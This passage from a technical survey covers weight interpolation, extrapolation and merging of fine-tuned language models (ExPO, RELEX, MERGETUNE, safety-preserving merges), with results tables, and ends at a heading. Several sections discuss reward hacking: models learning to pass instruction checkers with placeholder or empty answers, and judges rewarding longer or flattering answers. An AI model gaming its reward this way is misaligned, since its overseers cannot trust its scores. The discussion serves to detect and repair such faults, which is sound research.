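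Zheng and colleagues expect the slope to be positive in most released models, because the KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference during training and the reward affects the weights only through sampled text, which makes it a noisy training signal. *EpiCoDe* (2025) relies on the same condition for fine-tuned models generally, on the grounds that language models are usually undertrained. The penalty argument fits the derivation in the previous section, where blending two models' outputs at λ = 2 matched training with half the KL penalty, so extrapolation should help if the penalty was too strong.

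Extrapolation can make a tuned model worse even when that model is better than its reference. In the earlier example where real quality peaked at λ = 0.7, the tuned model beat the reference, but extrapolating beyond it would have reduced quality.

Now suppose that training did stop short, and that performance on the target task peaks at λ = 1.3. With the same parabolas as before, and the tuned model's gain and damage as 100%:

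| λ | Gain on target | Damage on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 83% | 49% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 103% | 121% |
| 1.3 | 106% | 169% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 256% |

Extrapolating to the peak adds only 6% to the gain and makes the damage 1.69 times as large, whereas a step of the same size back toward the base model gives up 17% of the gain and removes half the damage. So even when extrapolation improves performance on the target, it can do too much damage to be worthwhile for a model that is already over-specialised. Extrapolation helps the target more if training stopped much earlier. With a peak at λ = 3, going to 1.5 adds 35% to the gain, though the damage still grows to 2.25 times its size.

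### Twelve chat models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve released models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, each tuned by DPO or RLHF from a public SFT checkpoint. They tried values of λ between 1.1 and 1.5 on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and kept the value that gave the highest average score from a separate reward model.

All twelve models improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points, averaging 2.1. Tülu 2 70B gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%. Many of the gains are within sampling error, and seven of the twelve MT-Bench gains are below 0.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, but chance alone is unlikely to produce improvements in all twelve models. For seven models the chosen λ was 1.5, the end of the range, so their best value may be beyond it.

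Scores on the held-out tests changed less evenly. MMLU changed by less than a point in every model, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, rose in all twelve. GSM8K rose in six models and fell in six. One Zephyr model went from 11.4% to 27.3% at λ = 1.1. Such a small step is unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so it probably changed how the model sets out its answers. A Llama 3 model dropped from 67.3% to 59.6%, about four standard errors, while its score on MT-Bench, which tests chat, rose from 8.08 to 8.45. Its average over the six held-out tests fell by only 0.7 points, so a team looking only at the average could easily overlook the drop in maths.

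### Replacing training with a longer step

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues started from one SFT model, Zephyr 7B, and ran DPO with different shares of 61,000 preference pairs. They then extrapolated each tuned model, this time allowing much larger values of λ. The reference model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7%.

| Data used | Win rate after DPO, % | λ chosen | Win rate after extrapolation, % |
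|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 26 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 9 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 3.5 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 1.5 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 1.3 | 20.2 |

A model trained on 20% of the data reached 21.3% with extrapolation, against 17.3% for a model trained on all the data without it. The gap is about two standard errors and comes from one run of each kind. Extrapolating the fully trained model closes most of the gap, so it is fairer to say that a fifth of the data did about as well as all of it when both models were extrapolated. In the published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) count training steps instead of data and claim that 20% of the steps plus extrapolation beat the full run.

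A λ of 26 is large, but it multiplies a very small weight difference. If each run moved the weights in proportion to its amount of data, the five chosen models would all be between 0.6 and 1.3 times as far from the reference as the fully trained model is. On that assumption, extrapolation mostly covered the distance that a longer run would have covered.

### Where ExPO failed

Extrapolation amplifies everything in the weight difference, including unwanted behaviours. In the run with 40% of the data, even a small step past the tuned model made the answers much longer, without a lasting rise in reward. The preferred answers in the training data average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so the model could easily learn length as a shortcut.

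Zheng and colleagues saw the same thing when they kept to 20% of the data but trained harder, with a higher learning rate or more passes. The tuned models scored somewhat better than before, but when extrapolated they peaked at a lower reward than the lightly trained model did. A small extrapolation step again produced longer answers with little benefit. They attribute this to overfitting, but over-optimisation seems the better word, since the models also gave longer answers on new prompts. This counts against using extrapolation as a repair, because the most heavily trained models are the most likely to need repair.

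The choice of reference model matters too. Extrapolating from the raw base of Mistral 7B past its SFT version lowered the reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches a model to follow instructions without moving it steadily towards what people prefer, so extrapolation has no such trend to continue. However, *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) extrapolated seven SFT models away from their base models and reports failure only for Mistral-Nemo. Performance typically rose with λ at first and then fell.

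Two instruction-tuned Mistral models collapsed when extrapolated, as one would expect, because they have different base models. Successive releases of the same chat model, one pair from OpenChat and one from Google's Gemma, neither collapsed nor improved. If the newer model was not trained from the older one, quality may peak between them and already be falling at the newer model, even if the newer model is better than the older one. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that rewards dropped sharply as soon as the weights were extrapolated beyond either of two models, one tuned for realism and the other for adversarial behaviour.

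Developers can also overshoot by accident when they add together the weight differences of several specialists. Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) tested this in *Altair-Nidhogg* on a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. They subtracted the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned version from each of four specialists, then added the four differences back to that version at full strength. General accuracy fell by 9.0 points. Adding a quarter of each difference, which is the same as averaging the specialists, raised accuracy by 1.7 points and kept slightly more of the specialists' skills. The differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 (1 would mean identical directions). Four equally long differences this similar add up to a change about three times as long as any one of them, so the full sum partly extrapolated along whatever the specialists had in common.

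### Whether the judges could miss over-optimisation

Zheng and colleagues used a reward model to choose λ for the ExPO models and GPT-4 to judge the chat results. Sensibly, they picked a reward model that had played no part in training the twelve models, but judges trained on similar preferences tend to share biases, especially towards longer answers. On average the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 4.4 points, twice the length-controlled gain, so about half the apparent improvement seems to have come from longer answers. Length control wouldn't correct for a more confident tone or flattery.

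The first-order argument does not protect against over-optimisation, because it applies equally to a proxy and to real quality. Suppose the judge's score peaks at λ = 1.5 while real quality peaks at 0.7. At λ = 1.2, the gain in score is 108% of the tuned model's, but the gain in real quality is only 60% of the tuned model's. At λ = 1.4, the gain in score reaches 112%, while real quality has fallen back to the base model's level. A team that chose λ by the judge's score would see it improve all the way to λ = 1.5.

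Nobody has shown that this happened to the twelve models. The rise in TruthfulQA scores is some evidence of real improvement, and the unchanged MMLU scores rule out general damage. Still, the experiments can't distinguish better answers from answers that only appeal more to the judges. Blind human ratings of the same prompts at λ = 1 and at the chosen λ would do much to settle the question.

### Extrapolating away from a known fault

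Programming contests make the problem easier to study, because a full set of tests can catch failures that a weak reward does not penalise. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used RLVR to train models to write contest programs. They started every model from the same SFT checkpoint, used the same tasks, and varied only the strictness of the reward, from the loosest, which required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100, to the strictest, which required it to pass every test. A loose reward encourages brute-force programs that get small cases right but take far too long on large ones.

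They then drew a line through the weights of a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one. The reference model isn't on this line, so positions along it are not values of λ as used so far. The loose model is at 0 and the strict model is at 1. On hard problems, moving from 0 to 1 steadily reduced the number of programs that ran out of time or memory and increased the number that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

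The same trade-off continued beyond the strict model. The solve rate stayed nearly flat between positions −0.5 and 1.5. It fell at positions much further out, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before producing a readable program. The safe range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights than for one with 32 billion.

At position 2, the extrapolated model also wrote faster programs than the strict model. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). Where the strict model's program took more than a second, the average speed-up was 1.30 times. A language-model judge compared the code in cases with a clear speed-up and attributed nearly half of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures.

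A program that times out may be wrong as well as slow, which is a concern for these results. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues reran such programs with 100 times the time limit, and 16% to 40% of them passed every test. After further checks, they relabelled 5% to 32% as wrong, depending on the setting, and the trade-off remained.

This is the clearest case of extrapolation suppressing a fault that a weak reward had encouraged, but the model solved different hard problems without getting better at them overall. Of the hard problems, 24% were solved at every position tested, 28% at none and 47% only at some. A pool of five models from along the line therefore did better than the best single model when both had 250 attempts per problem. The gain in pass@250 was 3.3%, though choosing the pool on the same problems inflated it somewhat.

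The method probably worked here, though it had shown no benefit for the OpenChat and Gemma pairs, because the two models differed in only one respect. Their weight difference mainly represents the habit of writing slow programs, so moving away from the loose model weakens that habit. Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2 in the first section worked on the same principle. Someone with a constraint-trained model could similarly train a second copy with a reward that also protects answer quality, such as CALIF, and extrapolate from the original past the second copy. This would require another training run and quite possibly lower constraint satisfaction below what CALIF alone achieves.

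### Predicting the rest of a training run

Other researchers extrapolate to save computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved checkpoints throughout RLVR runs and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. For more than 70% of the weights in their main run, the line explained over 70% of the variation. In SFT of the same base model, the line typically explained about 40%.

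They attribute this to noise. RLVR scores each answer as a whole, so any single step rewards some bad tokens and penalises some good ones. Over many steps these errors largely cancel, leaving a steady drift towards patterns that are common in successful answers. Adding artificial noise to SFT also made its path straighter, up to a point.

If the weights follow a straight path during training, two early checkpoints should predict a later one. Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300 to later steps and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024. The score rose until about step 900 and then fell. Step 900 corresponds to λ = 3 when step 300 is the tuned model.

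A long step is risky even when the direction is roughly right, because extrapolation multiplies the error along with the drift. If the change over the first 300 steps is a true drift d plus an error e, extrapolating to λ = 3 gives 3d + 3e. Real training for 900 steps also has a drift of 3d, but if the errors in each stretch of 300 steps are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is typically only √3, or about 1.7, times the size of e.

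Wang and colleagues therefore return to real training at intervals. They alternated 20 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones and passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training needed 1,100, which gives their headline speed-up of 6.1 times. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps on a gentler schedule, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. After 1,200 real steps, their method averaged 46.8% over three maths tests and one coding test, against 45.9% for ordinary training, but its coding score was slightly lower.

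*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) introduces RELEX, a method that filters out some of the error before extrapolating. It collects the changes in each weight matrix over the first part of a run, finds the single direction that accounts for most of them, and fits a straight line to the movement along it. On the MATH test, RELEX matched the full 500-step run with 15% of the training for two Qwen models, and came within about a point with 20% for a third. ExPO with the same amount of training scored 3 to 4 points below the full run.

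These settings look slightly flattering, since they are among the best from a sweep that Wei, Zhu and colleagues scored on the same test. The sweep also shows how badly a longer step can end. The next table gives MATH accuracy, in per cent, for predictions from only the first 50 steps:

| Model | Base | Real training, 500 steps | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
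| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |

When RELEX extrapolates from 50 steps to 1,000, all three models are past their peak by the end and the largest is far below its own base model, although the abstract reports continued improvement. Observing more steps before extrapolating doesn't reliably help. With 125 observed steps, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 85.6% at step 1,000, while the 4-billion-parameter model dropped to 50.9%. Nothing in the early training predicted which model would collapse, so a team has to test for collapse.

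A better model may also lie off the line. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined two checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run. They kept the dominant part of the weight difference from the more accurate checkpoint and took the rest from one that wrote shorter answers. For a small DeepSeek model, the combination beat the more accurate checkpoint on all nine maths tests, by 2.1 points on average, with shorter answers. On AIME 2024 it scored 54.2%, against 50.8% for the best of 19 checkpoints, but that gap is only four answers out of 120, so the consistency across nine tests is better evidence. No single λ can produce this combination, so even if scores fall in both directions from λ = 1, recombining parts of the model's training may still improve it.

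All of these training experiments tested maths or code, the abilities the runs had rewarded. They show that extrapolation can replace some of the training for these abilities, but not how it affects chat quality, calibration or knowledge. If extrapolation accurately predicted the result of a longer run, it would also reproduce any damage that run would have done.

### Which way to move

A team can find out whether to interpolate or extrapolate by building mixes at λ = 0.8 and 1.2 and comparing them with the tuned model on both independent ratings of the answers and held-out benchmark scores. Steps much smaller than this usually produce differences too small to distinguish from noise. If both measures improve at 1.2, training stopped too early, and extrapolation can continue it with little compute. This is most likely after a short run or one with a strong KL penalty.

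An over-specialised model will seldom look like that, because its held-out scores have already fallen. It could happen if the loss came early and had begun to reverse, for instance if a model's maths score dipped while it learned a new answer format and was recovering when training ended. More often the ratings will improve at 1.2 while the held-out scores fall, so extrapolation strengthens the speciality but further damages other abilities. That may be acceptable in a model with a single narrow job.

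If the benchmark score rises at λ = 1.2 and the ratings fall, the model is over-optimised and extrapolation will make it worse. The constraint-trained Tülu model was already over-optimised at λ = 1, so continuing along its weight difference would most likely produce more answers that pass the checker without addressing the question. To repair such a model by extrapolation, a team would have to extrapolate along a different line, from a model with the fault to a similar model with less of it, as in the programming experiment.

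## When mixing fails and when to change the training instead

Sometimes no value of λ in a sweep gives a mix worth keeping, whether it moves the tuned model toward the reference model or away from it. The likely reason is usually visible in the scores, and the fix is often a different reference model or different training.

### Every mix is worse than both models

If a mix scores below both the reference model and the tuned model on the same test, a loss barrier probably separates the two models. The clearest sign is that the mix does badly at something both models do well, such as writing grammatical sentences or stopping at the end of an answer.

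Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, report merges that did this badly. They tuned the image classifier CLIP with CoOp, a method that leaves CLIP's own weights alone and learns a few vectors to replace the words "a photo of a" in its text prompts. On each of 11 image collections, they trained on some of the categories and tested on those and on the rest. They then merged the tuned and original versions with two elaborate methods. TIES discards small weight changes and settles disagreements in sign before averaging. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the others to compensate. Accuracy, in per cent:

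| Model | Trained categories | New categories | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (reference) | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp (tuned) | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| TIES merge | 67.0 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| DARE merge | 75.9 | 66.0 | 70.6 |

The harmonic mean is an average that drops sharply if either score is low. Both merges have a lower harmonic mean than either original model, and TIES scores below both models even on the trained categories. Sending each image to CLIP or CoOp at random would score about 76.0 on the trained categories and 68.7 on new ones, better than either merge.

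Wang and colleagues suspect that the two versions are too far apart and have a barrier between them, but their picture of the barrier is only an illustration. The merging methods may be just as much the cause. When fine-tuning changed all of CLIP's weights, plain averaging raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 82.5% and accuracy on five shifted sets from 53.7% to 60.6%. CLIP itself scored 58.4% on the shifted sets. DARE left the same fine-tuned model's accuracy roughly unchanged. If an elaborate method gives a bad result, a plain mix is worth trying before attributing the result to a barrier.

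Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured barriers in Qwen 3.5 language models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They used a low-rank method similar to LoRA to train separate specialists in maths, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety, for up to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. The average barrier between two specialists grew throughout training but stayed below 0.35. They call this moderate and suggest that low-rank training kept the specialists close to their common starting point.

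Whether a barrier of 0.35 is moderate depends on how it was measured. If the loss is the usual average per token, a rise of 0.35 means the probability of the right token falls by about 30%, which is a lot. But they subtract the plain average of the two specialists' losses, so part of the barrier may only reflect unequal losses, as in the fourth section's example. They also measured the path between two specialists, and the path from a specialist back to its reference model may be smoother.

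The height of the barrier was a poor guide to the merged model's quality anyway. Averaging five heavily overtrained specialists cost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, while the TIES merge did best with specialists trained well past their lowest validation loss. (Kozodoi and colleagues note that an earlier study of smaller models found overtraining harmful for TIES as well.)

A team that sees a dip should first check that it is using the right chat template and tokenizer, then try values of λ close to 1, and then try mixing the tuned model with an earlier checkpoint from its own run. If every mix is still bad, the remaining option is more training.

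MERGETUNE is a form of such training. It starts from a blend of the two models and minimises

task loss + a × (distance from the reference weights)² + b × average task loss on the line to the tuned model

where a and b set the strength of the last two terms. The distance term stands in for CLIP's pretraining data, which is not public. It rests on the assumption that the pretraining loss is lowest at the reference weights and rises equally fast in every direction. Applied to CoOp, this raised accuracy on new categories to 74.0%, while accuracy on the trained ones was still 80.8%, for a harmonic mean of 77.2%.

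Most of that gain is possible without a repair stage. With b set to zero, the method reduces to the existing method KgCoOp, which penalises distance from CLIP during the original tuning and scored 77.0%. A team that can retrain could add this penalty from the start. The line term raises the score slightly further, but training takes three to five times as long as with KgCoOp.

### Scores that only trade places

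More often, mixing works smoothly but doesn't improve the model. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an instruction-trained model that answers questions about images. One copy had SFT on long worked solutions, and the other had reinforcement learning on the same 34,000 questions. SFT helped most on the hardest questions and hurt on easy ones, while reinforcement learning helped at every level of difficulty.

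They then mixed the two copies in several proportions. Accuracy changed roughly steadily from one end to the other, rising with the SFT share on one test and falling on the other four. The best mix had 25% of the SFT model. The next table compares it with the score expected from sending a random quarter of the questions to the SFT model and the rest to the other copy:

| Test | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Expected from random choice | Mix |
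|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 29.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| MathVerse | 47.2 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| MathVista | 65.6 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| MMMU | 53.6 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 53.7 |
| MMStar | 60.8 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| Average | 51.4 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 54.3 |

The mix is almost exactly as good as random choice, and worse on average than the reinforcement-learning model alone. (Neither copy was the other's reference model, so this is a test of mixing in general.)

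The likely reason is that the two strengths depend on incompatible ways of answering. The SFT model's answers were more than ten times as long as the other model's. On MathVision it wrote "wait" 249,091 times, while the other model never did. Medium-length answers may be too short for the hard questions and too long for the easy ones. A system that recognised hard questions and sent only those to the SFT model could beat both models, but it would need to keep both in memory and judge difficulty reliably.

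A mix is a plain trade between a tuned model and its reference when its scores lie on the straight line between theirs. A useful mix scores above that line, but may do so only slightly. In the quadratic model of the fourth section, the halfway mix keeps 75% of the gain, against 50% on the line. For an 11-point gain on IFEval, that puts the mix 2.8 points above the line, which is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a small benchmark may not be enough to tell a good mix from a plain trade.

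### The wrong reference model

Mixing moves a model towards its reference model in every respect, which is why mixing Gemma with its raw base undid much of its safety training. Mixing with an aligned reference, one already trained to refuse harmful requests, can restore safety.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this early on. They gave three aligned models SFT on reasoning, medical advice, code or tool use, none of it harmful, and mixed each tuned model with the aligned model it came from. They chose λ by performance on the new task alone. A separate classifier then judged the models' answers to 330 harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers, in per cent, for some of the twelve combinations:

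| Model and task | Reference | After SFT | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical advice | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 9.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Mixing lowered the share of harmful answers in ten of the twelve combinations, and performance on the new task rose in nine. The safety scores weren't used to choose λ, so selection can't explain the improvement in safety. But the mixes were often still less safe than the reference. In the last row, SFT had made Qwen slightly safer and mixing reversed this, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Farn and colleagues warn that a mix may inherit unsafe behaviour from its reference.

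They also tried spherical interpolation on the medical Llama model. It scored slightly better on the medical task than the straight-line mix, but gave harmful answers to 24.3% of the requests, compared with 4.1% for the straight-line mix. The two methods give nearly the same model at the same λ, so the selection rule probably led to a larger λ for the spherical mix. A team that chooses λ by target performance alone can easily end up with an unsafe mix.

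If the domain training did the damage, the aligned model is the only sensible one to mix with, because mixing with the raw base would also undo part of the alignment. A team with all three checkpoints could also scale the alignment change and the domain change separately, for example to recover some calibration lost in alignment without weakening the domain skill. It would then have to test again for lost safety.

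The spectral method described in the section on choosing weights recovered a Qwen model's refusals, which is more recent evidence that an aligned reference helps. But averaging can dilute safety when it comes from only one of the models. Kozodoi and colleagues averaged five 4-billion-parameter specialists, only one of which had trained on safety, and the resulting model refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests. When the specialists were heavily overtrained, it refused 6.0%.

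### An exploit that survives

Mixing may make a bad behaviour less common without removing it. An average quality score can miss what remains, so testers need prompts that are likely to make the model cheat.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote such prompts and called them trip wires. One asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets and gives a placeholder as an example. A model that has learned to exploit the checker copies the placeholder, which has the right brackets but no title. Other trip wires catch empty list entries, a letter repeated to reach a required count, and section markers copied with nothing between them. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which the model's answer matches at least one known trick.

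When only programs graded the answers in training, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. Guo and colleagues then added a check on whether the answer does what the user wanted, and report that it reduced the hack rate on trap prompts from 14.5% to 7.6%. The rate on ordinary prompts is presumably lower, but the test misses any trick that isn't on its list.

They changed the reward, and nobody has run a similar test on a mixed model. But whichever method makes an exploit rarer, the remaining cases matter most if the faulty checker stays in use. Suppose mixing cuts an exploit from 40% of answers to 2%. If the developers resume training with the old reward, and each step raises the odds of the exploit by 10%, it will be back at 40% after 37 steps. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting from the SFT checkpoint worked better than continuing from a mix.

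The problem can return without further training. If a system generates 16 answers and uses the same checker to choose one, at least one answer is an exploit 28% of the time, and the checker may well select it.

Finding no exploits doesn't prove a repair either. If testers see none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% limit of 3/n. Testers should keep the trip wires out of training and the choice of λ, because a mix chosen for its low hack rate may avoid only the tricks they detect.

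### Why reinforcement-trained models merge better

Some of these problems depend on how the model was trained. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks, by SFT or by reinforcement learning, and merged the specialists in pairs. Each score is an average over that specialist's merges with the others:

| Task | SFT alone | SFT, plain average | SFT, TIES | RL alone | RL, plain average | RL, TIES |
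|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61.9 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 49.2 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 37.8 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 54.4 | 53.1 |

When merged using TIES, the reinforcement-trained models lost 7.1% of their performance on average and the SFT models lost 19%. With plain averaging, the losses were closer, at 17% and 22% respectively, because puzzle scores collapsed for both. Excluding the puzzles, they were about 5% and 12%. With TIES, reinforcement-trained models also lost less than SFT models when trained with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, and at sizes of 3 and 24 billion weights.

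Ren and colleagues give three reasons.

The first, which Zhu and colleagues also gave, is that learning from the model's own answers changes the weights less. For maths, the weight difference had a length of 6.50 after SFT on other people's answers, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Switching to the model's own answers therefore accounts for much of the reduction, without a change of algorithm.

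Updates also shrink as the model succeeds. If an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, and the model succeeds with probability p, correct answers have an advantage of 1 − p and wrong ones −p. The average size of the advantage is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This average is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.02 when p is 0.99. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average becomes 2√(p(1 − p)), which falls from 1 to 0.2 over the same range. Ren and colleagues contrast this with SFT, which gives every example full weight throughout training. This slightly overstates the difference, because SFT updates also shrink once the model assigns high probability to the example answers.

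Reinforcement learning trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. When Ren and colleagues set the advantage of all wrong answers to zero, the maths score fell from 64.6 to 58.5 and the models lost more performance when merged.

Moving an SFT specialist towards another one hurt it, but random changes of the same size barely hurt either kind of model, so the damage came from conflicting changes rather than from disturbance in general.

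This is somewhat encouraging for mixing back, because a smaller weight difference makes a barrier less likely. But plain averaging halves each specialist's weight difference, just as a mix at λ = 0.5 does, and some skills may not survive that. The puzzle model lost more than half its score. A small weight difference can also encode an exploit as easily as a skill, so a model trained on a faulty reward could mix with its base without a barrier and still offer only a trade-off.

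### Changing the reward

If the reward is wrong, the most direct remedy is to correct it and train again. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this on their constraint-trained model by adding a reward model that judges general quality. Let V be the program's reward for meeting the constraints and S the reward model's score. The new reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
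- V if V is 0 or less.

They chose 7 because it is roughly the reward model's average score. After 1,100 steps of training, the results were:

| Test | Reference | Program's reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training with the combined reward avoided 84% of the loss in chat quality and kept 45% of the gain on IFEval and 24% of the gain on IFBench. Choosing at random between the two original models would have kept only 16% of the gains for the same chat quality. Any weight mix of the two models should have to beat both this baseline and the combined reward's results. The combined reward's improvement on IFBench is just over one standard error, so it is unclear whether the model got any better at new types of constraint.

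On hard constraints, where good answers rarely pass, the combined reward still teaches the exploit, though the scores don't show it. With V = 1, a good answer that meets the constraint earns 2, a useless answer that meets it earns 0.5, and a helpful answer that misses it earns 0. Suppose the model writes three helpful answers that fail and one useless answer, such as "config", that passes. GRPO gives the useless answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get from the program's reward alone, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the smaller reward.

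IFDecorator closes this gap with a stricter rule. An answer earns 1 if it passes the programs' checks, meets any criteria that a language model has to judge (such as style), and passes the intent check, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, all four answers would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. To make such groups rarer, Guo and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of each training prompt by adding constraints until a model passed some of the time but not always. When they didn't filter out prompts that were too hard, the IFEval score dropped by 4.6 points.

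With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reference, the score on IFEval rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, and the score on FollowBench, which has more open-ended constraints, rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. The average across 12 general tests stayed about the same, at 67.2% against 67.0%. Training without the intent check reached 90.0% on IFEval but produced a high hack rate, so the model with the lower IFEval score behaved better.

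The intent check needs a capable judge for every training answer, and the main runs used a 32-billion-parameter model. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, IFEval still rose to 81.9%, but the general average fell by 2.3 points. The judge is also another proxy, so training for longer, or with a weaker judge, could teach a model to write answers that only appear to meet the user's intent.

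The two methods are hard to choose between because their experiments used different starting models and different tests. Guo and colleagues also did not report AlpacaEval 2, the score that fell so far in the Tülu experiment. The intent check has the better rule for hard prompts, while the reward model can distinguish good answers from acceptable ones. A team with neither a judge nor a reward model could use CALIF, described in the second section.

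### Training abilities together or in turn

If the reward is accurate but training damaged other abilities, a team can retrain on everything at once, train in stages, distil several models into one, or merge them. Chen and colleagues tried all of these with SFT and reinforcement learning, starting from the same vision-language model. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests:

| Method | Average, % |
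|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.3 |
| SFT only | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 55.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 51.4 |
| Both in alternation, with SFT only on questions the model always fails | 53.6 |
| Gradual change from SFT to reinforcement learning | 54.9 |
| Distillation of both models' answers into one | 54.0 |
| Merging the two models' weights | 54.3 |

No method beat reinforcement learning alone. Merging did about as well as methods that need more resources, which is a reason to try it first. Distillation involved running SFT on 243,000 collected answers, mostly correct ones from the reinforcement-learning model. On MMStar, the distilled model wrote answers about ten times as long as the reinforcement-learning model's and scored 3.8 points lower.

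Reinforcement learning after SFT did not recover the performance lost during SFT. SFT lowered the MMStar score from 63.2 to 60.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 60.9, whereas reinforcement learning without SFT raised it to 66.5. Shortening the SFT stage did not help. This result comes from one model and one dataset, and the same order of stages works well in many language-model recipes, but a team can't count on a later stage to repair the damage from an earlier one.

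Chen and colleagues also found a simple way to protect existing abilities: keep the questions that the reference model always answers correctly. When they removed these questions, as many recipes do to save time, average accuracy after reinforcement learning was 52.8%, compared with 55.1% when they kept them. The questions give GRPO no reward signal, but the KL penalty still applies to them, which keeps the model's answers to easy questions close to the original ones. Without the penalty, accuracy was 52.9%. The penalty may have worked better here than in the experiments with faulty rewards because the reward was accurate, so the penalty only had to prevent forgetting and instability.

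### Learning rate and length of training

Smaller adjustments, such as changing the learning rate, can also help and require no more than repeating the run. A team should compare learning rates on held-out tests as well as the target benchmark, because the target benchmark did not show most of the damage to the image classifiers in the first section.

If a team plans to average several models later, a very low rate may be a mistake. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, relate the benefit of averaging to the amount of randomness in training, which they estimate as

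noise = η / (B × (1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples per step, and μ is the momentum, the share of the previous movement that carries over into each step. Doubling both η and B leaves the noise unchanged. In small image classifiers, averaging helped little at very low noise, most at moderate noise, and less at higher noise. Classifiers trained at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.2 were each about 75% accurate, but averaging pairs of them added 0.2 percentage points at the lower rate and 1.2 at the higher. A two-layer language model showed a similar benefit from higher rates.

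This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that the smallest updates merged best. They measured how much specialists in different tasks lose when merged, while Zhang and colleagues measured how much two models trained on the same task gain, and nearly identical models have little to gain from averaging. Neither experiment mixed a tuned model with its reference, so for that purpose a lower learning rate is still a reasonable way to limit forgetting.

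Training length matters in a similar way. In the experiment by Kozodoi and colleagues, plain averages were best when each specialist trained for 0.25 to 0.75 times as long as it took to reach its lowest validation loss, while the TIES merges were usually best at 1.5 to 5 times as long. A team should therefore save checkpoints throughout the run and test several in the mix, since the best model on its own may not be the best one to merge.

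### From symptom to remedy

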